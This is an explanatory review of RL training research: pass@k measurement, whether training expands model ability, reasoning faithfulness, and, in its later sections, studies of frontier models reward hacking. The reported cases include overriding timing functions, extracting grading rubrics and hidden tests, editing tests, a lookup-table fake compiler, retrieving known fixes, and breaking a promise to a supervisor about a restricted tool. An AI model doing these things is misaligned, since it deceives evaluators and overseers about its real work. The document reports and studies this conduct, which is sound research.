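A random-reward control shows how much of an improvement comes from the reward, but not whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not. To find out, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem and compare how many each model solves at least once.

### How pass@k works

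If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. Since researchers don't know p, they sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k responses drawn from the n include at least one correct one:

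pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct responses out of eight, pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or about 0.46. Putting p = 2/8 into the first formula gives 0.44, and estimates made that way are too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

This average can fall while pass@1 rises, as in an invented benchmark with two problems:

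| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 50% | 95% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.6% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

The trained model is nearly twice as accurate on a single attempt, but it usually fails problem B even with 256 attempts.

### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across many models. On six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested two programming models and one that solves mathematical problems that include pictures. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them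 once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training sharpens the base model's distribution, making existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. Six training algorithms gave similar results. The trained models' responses vary less, but raising the sampling temperature to restore variety did not close the gap with the base model at large k.

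They also found that the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could plausibly have written them. This evidence is weaker because it covers 16 responses to each of two problems, and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. If one decisive step in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in 10,000, it raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

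Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. In *RLVR vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found that distillation does not always produce such gains, and they suspect it does so only when it supplies new knowledge. They attribute the trouble with reinforcement learning to a trade-off, since it improves accuracy on easier questions at the expense of the hardest.

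Crossings like these can depend on very few problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B for 200 steps raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, as one year's AIME does, the decline would amount to one problem.

### Lucky guesses

The first objection is that the measure can reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64 per cent, chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives the same warning about any task with few possible answers. A base model with varied outputs may benefit more from lucky guesses than a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer.

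Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, but the AIME sample is tiny.

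Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for chain of thought), replaces c in the formula with d, the number of responses that have both a right answer and sound reasoning:

CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 10 of 1,024 responses have the right answer, but only one of those 10 also has sound reasoning. Pass@256 is then about 94 per cent, while CoT-pass@256 is 25 per cent.

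They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes a lot of physics.

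This is good evidence that pass@k overstates the ability of base models on hard problems with short answers, but it comes from one pair of models and depends on a language-model judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and also reported results that counted a solution only if every verdict on it was favourable. That rule reduces the risk of accepting flawed solutions, but it wouldn't correct a bias against the base model's writing style.

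Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where guessing is also an unlikely explanation because a solution has to pass a set of tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose model kept its lead over the base model on a newer version of one of the benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and q the share of responses with sound reasoning. In large groups, GRPO's average advantages are

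sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning. The argument has the same form as Rad and colleagues' analysis of noisy verifiers. If we treat the answer check as a verifier of reasoning, its false positive rate is β and its false negative rate is 1 − α, so J equals α − β.

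Here too, training gives the model no incentive to drop flawed reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

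### Gains that a falling average can hide

Average pass@k can fall even if the model has learned something new, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training makes such losses likely. If one of eight sampled responses to a problem is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 1. Further training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the policy on a few favoured solutions, which can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer.

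During 20 passes of training on the MATH training set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Most of these gains came early, and a larger number of problems that the model had previously solved went unsolved in 256 attempts after training. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 0.3 per cent on a problem has only a slightly better than even chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so testing the same model twice would also show gains and losses.

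A second experiment is more convincing. Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would make no update from these failed attempts, but their rule lowers the probability of each sampled wrong answer, which leaves more probability for other approaches.

They then developed a method that gives these problems most of the weight. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the base model solved 16 within 256 attempts (a pass@256 of 53.3 per cent), ordinary GRPO solved 14 (46.7 per cent) and the new method solved 19 (63.3 per cent). On two larger benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Minerva, the new method only matched the base model's pass@256, at 78.5 and about 81 per cent respectively. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the method prevents a loss of coverage than that it adds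 coverage. Its single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench was 37.1 per cent, lower than GRPO's 39.6.

Results also depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning, and coverage does not always shrink. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning directly from a general pretraining checkpoint and found that pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising.

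### Longer training

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model comes from ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training that combines a KL penalty with periodic resets. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model initially struggled. ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers also acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

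A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), explains how such long training works. A KL penalty against a fixed reference model holds the policy back more as the policy moves away from that model. The team therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy whenever progress stalled or scores fell. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles.

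Those are single-attempt scores, so they don't settle the question of coverage. It is also unclear whether the length of training is what matters. In *Ring-Zero* and in Chen and colleagues' run, most of the newly solvable problems appeared early. The resets or the variety of tasks may have contributed more to ProRL's result than the number of steps.

### Problems with no initial success

GRPO cannot learn from a problem while every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such problems solvable for the model. In each of three rounds, the researchers sampled 256 responses per problem to find the limit of the model's current ability. They picked ten problems that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond the 256-attempt limit. They fine-tuned the model on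 a teacher model's solutions to those 20 problems, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 problems unsolved. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others. The figure of 538 is uncertain because it includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while that model's benchmark scores imply only about 53.

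The average change under ordinary training is small, but results differ widely between models. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by about 14 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by about 15, so neither sharpening nor expansion describes its effect on every model.

The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning alone can expand coverage, since a teacher supplied solutions. Some starting scores are also implausibly low. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues considered good enough to judge competition mathematics scored only 15.2 per cent on MATH-500 at its first attempt in this experiment. A length limit may have cut off its responses, or the prompt may not have suited it. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish an answer.

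### Agents that use tools

Giving an agent more attempts cannot always make up for allowing too few steps in each one. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore use pass@(k,T), the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts with at most T rounds of tool use each.

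Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where search was available.

| Task | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
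| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do, especially on dependent searches. The counts are too small to establish this. On the mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three, leaving the total unchanged. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The net gain is also the same for both kinds of search.

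The comparison with supervised fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. A model trained on expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the dependent-search problems. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine problems that this model could not, and missed only one that this model solved. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. On this task, learning from its own attempts preserved the model's abilities better than imitating expert solutions did. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to how the agent used what it found. They describe training as reweighting strategies the base model already had, which is close to Yue and colleagues' view.

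### Combining existing skills

In artificial tasks, researchers can control what a model practises and then test it on combinations it has not seen. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) did this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, the number puzzle on which Khalifa and colleagues based Countdown-Code. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After training, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on and used tree shapes absent from training, so they were reusing parts of solutions. The models learned balanced trees first and remained weak on trees that branch mainly to the right.

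Models seem to get better at combining skills when they train on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.7 per cent accuracy on these chains after training on the pairs, compared with 46.4 per cent after training on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

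The skills a model has before training also matter. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills only if it already has the separate ones. Having them may still not be enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five algebra problems when their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the models had every separate skill. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills.

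None of these studies shows a model gaining a wholly new method from training, and two tests for this were negative. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Success rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 per cent on unseen combinations of features, such as a rotating box that also moves, but stayed near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, limited gains on their combinations, and almost none on problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that skills are easier to combine in programming because a program can join existing modules without a new line of reasoning.

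These results make sharpening harder to distinguish from expansion. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, independently. It completes the whole task about six times in a million, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the task 35 per cent of the time. The task would then appear newly solvable under pass@k, even though training only made existing skills more reliable.

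### Why reliability is a real gain

Higher reliability also counts as a real improvement when judging over-optimisation. If pass@1, measured with a correct verifier, has risen on unseen problems, the true reward has risen even if pass@256 has not. When a wrong answer becomes more common because it fools the verifier, only the proxy reward rises.

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can recognise the right answer among the k attempts. If one response in a hundred is correct, a user who asks a hundred times still has to identify it. Raising the success rate from 1 to 50 per cent reduces the average number of attempts needed from 100 to two. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases may not get a second attempt.

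Lost coverage still matters, especially where a checker can select the one successful attempt, as with formal proofs. It can also limit further training, since GRPO needs at least an occasional success to learn from.

### Matched budgets and unseen problems

Even comparing single-attempt accuracy can mislead if the two models are tested under different conditions. A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time has a pass@5 of 67 per cent, so comparing a trained model's pass@5 with a base model's pass@1 would show a large gain even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. The table gives their results on AIME 2024.

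| Model | Published score | Score under common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, trained with ProRL | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Six of the seven scores fell, by up to 16 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Tu and colleagues say that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. Some scores on other benchmarks rose, such as the Nemotron model's, which gained 6.4 points on AMC but lost 8.7 on Minerva. The retest shows that the scores are sensitive to the setup. It includes only trained models, so it does not show that their improvements over the base models were false.

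The base model's starting score matters just as much. Chen and colleagues accepted an answer if any boxed expression in the response was right, which helped the base model on every benchmark. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5 per cent on MATH-500 before training and 77.5 after GRPO, a gain of 13 points. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the same model finished at a similar 78.5 per cent, but its gain looked more than twice as large because it started at 49.4.

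A score can also change because the model declines fewer questions. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted, at 34.6 per cent compared with 27.5 per cent for V3. Tu and colleagues found no such improvement with Qwen2.5-32B. Its unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 76 after fine-tuning on R1's solutions and to 63 in the version trained by reinforcement learning, but accuracy on shared questions stayed between 17.1 and 17.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on R1's solutions was enough to remove most of the refusals, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of such changes.

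Training reward can rise without a matching gain on unseen problems, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' run, success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 rose together for the first five passes through the data. Over the next 15 passes, reward rose mostly because the model became more reliable on familiar problems. Training success rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72 per cent. Over the same period, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, and pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

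In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) produced a similar gap by altering the training updates. Every ten steps of a Countdown run, they kept only the single strongest direction of change in each weight matrix and discarded the rest. Ordinary GRPO earned much more training reward than this restricted version, but its accuracy on test problems was only marginally higher. They infer that much of the extra reward came from fitting the training problems. The weaker changes still had some use, since removing them from finished models usually lowered scores for safety, general knowledge and following instructions.

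### Whether answers depend on the stated steps

A model can answer unseen problems correctly and still not use the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short. They stop it after each token in turn, make the model answer at once, and see how likely it is to give its original answer. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

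CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the original answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the probability is 90 per cent before any reasoning and stays there, CIR is zero. If it is 10 per cent for the first half of the reasoning and 90 per cent for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

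Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. They delete the final answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini for an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without containing every step.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks, such as rotating matrices and solving small sudokus, with rewards for correct answers only. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, and SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

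CIR can be low even when the answer depended on the reasoning. If the decisive calculation comes in the first tenth of the text and the rest is checking, the same jump from 10 to 90 per cent gives a CIR of only 0.04. Yu and colleagues therefore trained other models to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the models that reasoned. On tasks where either measure was high, the models trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. So on the first group of tasks, the model could learn to answer correctly without the steps it wrote down.

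These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding answers improves reasoning, because they asked whether the steps were valid, while Yu and colleagues asked whether the answer depended on them. The tasks also differ. A model can rarely solve an AIME problem without working through it, so sound reasoning brings much more reward than flawed reasoning. On a small matrix puzzle, a model that can work out the answer internally gets the same reward whether or not the steps it writes are useful.

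Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without examples. With enough examples, final accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent.

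The other remedy, which needs no expert examples, is to add either CIR or SR to the reward. When Yu and colleagues did this, both measures generally rose while accuracy stayed about the same. The new reward is also a proxy, and a model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so that GPT-4o-mini receives the question in both cases. Yu and colleagues therefore removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring, and the reasoning still improved on this stricter test.

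## Observations of frontier models: exploited tests and independently checked results

Most training experiments use small models because few researchers can afford to train large ones. Outsiders can usually test frontier models, the most capable of their time, only after training is finished. These tests can show whether a model exploits weak checks and whether it solves hard problems when the check is sound, but they seldom show how much reinforcement learning contributed to either.

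### Cheating in outside evaluations

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. In one case, cited in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), OpenAI's o3 tricked the scoring program by replacing the function that measures time. METR also tried different instructions. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the hacking rate was 80 per cent both with the original prompt and when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

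METR's risk report for February and March 2026 describes similar behaviour in a newer model. According to Rogero, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat, successfully or not, in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. It mostly did this by trying to extract the grading rubric from the testing software.

Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's main measurement unusable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to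 reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first row may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this strong. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but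 METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found this behaviour in cybersecurity tests, although it had not prompted any model to cheat. It used a language model to search its evaluation records for actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases, though any remaining false alarms would raise the rates. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the target and probed the evaluation software for answers.

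### Benchmarks built to catch exploits

Zhong and colleagues measured cheating with tasks that no honest solution can pass. They altered the tests in two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. They instructed the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test, so every pass is an exploit.

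When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and the model had more tools there, so it had more ways to cheat. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others returned an object that compares as equal to any value, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

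The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a looser prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest. For o3, the strictest prompt lowered the rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent, but letting the model hand the task over to a person lowered it to 9 per cent. The rates therefore depend on the instructions given. They also come from tasks that models cannot pass without cheating, which is the condition most favourable to cheating.

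*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that can be solved honestly. They include searching logs and speeding up a program, and the working directory contains shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. Thaman scored correctness by recomputing the results in an environment the model could not access, and separately searched the record of each run for exploits. A run can therefore count as both correct and exploitative. The harder variants require more honest work but offer the same shortcuts.

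| Model | Correct | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Of the 13 models, o3 had both the second-highest success rate and the second-highest exploit rate, while Opus 4.5 succeeded slightly more often without exploiting anything on the standard tasks. Success and shortcut-taking were thus largely separate. When Thaman closed most of the shortcuts, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, but average success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so the models could apparently do most of the tasks without the shortcuts they took.

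The two DeepSeek models share their architecture and original training, but V3's hacking rate was 0.6 per cent and R1-Zero's was 13.9 per cent. Thaman takes this difference as strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning goes with more hacking. However, V3 had also learned from examples of good responses, and R1-Zero had not. The gap may have arisen because reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts or because the examples taught V3 not to. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

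*SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), covers larger programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The coding agent can see tests of individual features, and hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. The measure is

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

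In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that looked up the answer whenever its input matched a visible test. This "compiler" passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier candidate from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search software kept whichever candidate had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler. Like best-of-n selection, this is over-optimisation without a change to the model's parameters.

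But deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones because its grouping function could not use columns from joined tables. Because such failures are unfinished work rather than cheating, the gap between visible and hidden test scores is a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though it does show how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

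That difference helps explain why findings conflict on whether stronger models exploit more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, as expected if most of the gap is unfinished work. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful, but only o3 used exploits on the standard tasks, so capability alone cannot explain the exploits. The Decoder reports that AISI similarly concluded that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influence how much a model cheats.

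### Gains that are partly real

Cursor, a company that sells coding tools and its own coding model, measured improvement and exploitation in the same models (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). It used SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, two benchmarks made up of real bugs whose fixes are public. A language model read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. It classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. Claude usually found the fix on the web, and sometimes in the project's version history.

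Jain then removed the version history and blocked nearly all internet access, and the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If the model had been unable to solve any of the bugs whose fixes it had retrieved, the score would have fallen by about 55 points (0.63 × 87.1) instead of 14. Assuming the model still solved the bugs it had solved without retrieving a fix, it could solve about three-quarters of the others (41 of 55 points) without looking up the answer.

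On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain tested successive versions of the model under both conditions.

| Model, at maximum effort | Open access | Restricted access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

From version 4.6 to version 4.8, the ordinary score rose by 14.8 points and the restricted score by 6.0. About 40 per cent of the apparent improvement remained when the model could not look up the fix. The models became better at fixing bugs and also relied more on looking up the answers. The gap between the two scores did not grow in the same way for OpenAI's models. It was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5 at comparable settings.

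The restricted score is also an imperfect measure of ability. Blocking the internet cuts off documentation that a programmer might reasonably consult, and it does not remove fixes that the model remembers from its original training. Cursor has a commercial interest because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, but its own model did worst in the audit, losing 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. NIST, the US standards institute, independently describes the same flaw in SWE-bench Verified, pointing out that a programmer fixing a new bug could not look up someone else's fix.

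The developer Poolside saw an agent exploit such a loophole during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement-learning run whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks did not jump. The agent had learned to find the reference solutions in the version history, much as the Qwen3-Coder-Next agent had learned to download them.

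### Models that do what they think the grader wants

An agent that looks up fixes may have learned only a habit that earned reward. Training could also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

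The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, according to which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is the behaviour, the measure is

grader gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

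where R is how often the model does f. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap. Using only one belief would be ambiguous, because a model that learns what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that was meant to increase its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without the tool.

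| o3 checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

They also tested neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 evaluations. The average gap rose during training when the documents set the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those other gaps should have grown as well.

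As a further check, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that the gap grew far less in a second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

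This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning changed a frontier model's motives as well as its skills, because it compares checkpoints from the same run. But it covers only one run, the trend varied between evaluations, and the released o3 had further training. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that something in the documents favoured the grader.

Reward-seeking is compatible with better reasoning. If the grader accepts only correct answers, the surest way to score well is to solve the problem, so the true reward rises too. The risk is that the grader makes mistakes, and a model that reasons about its grader can search for them instead of finding them by chance.

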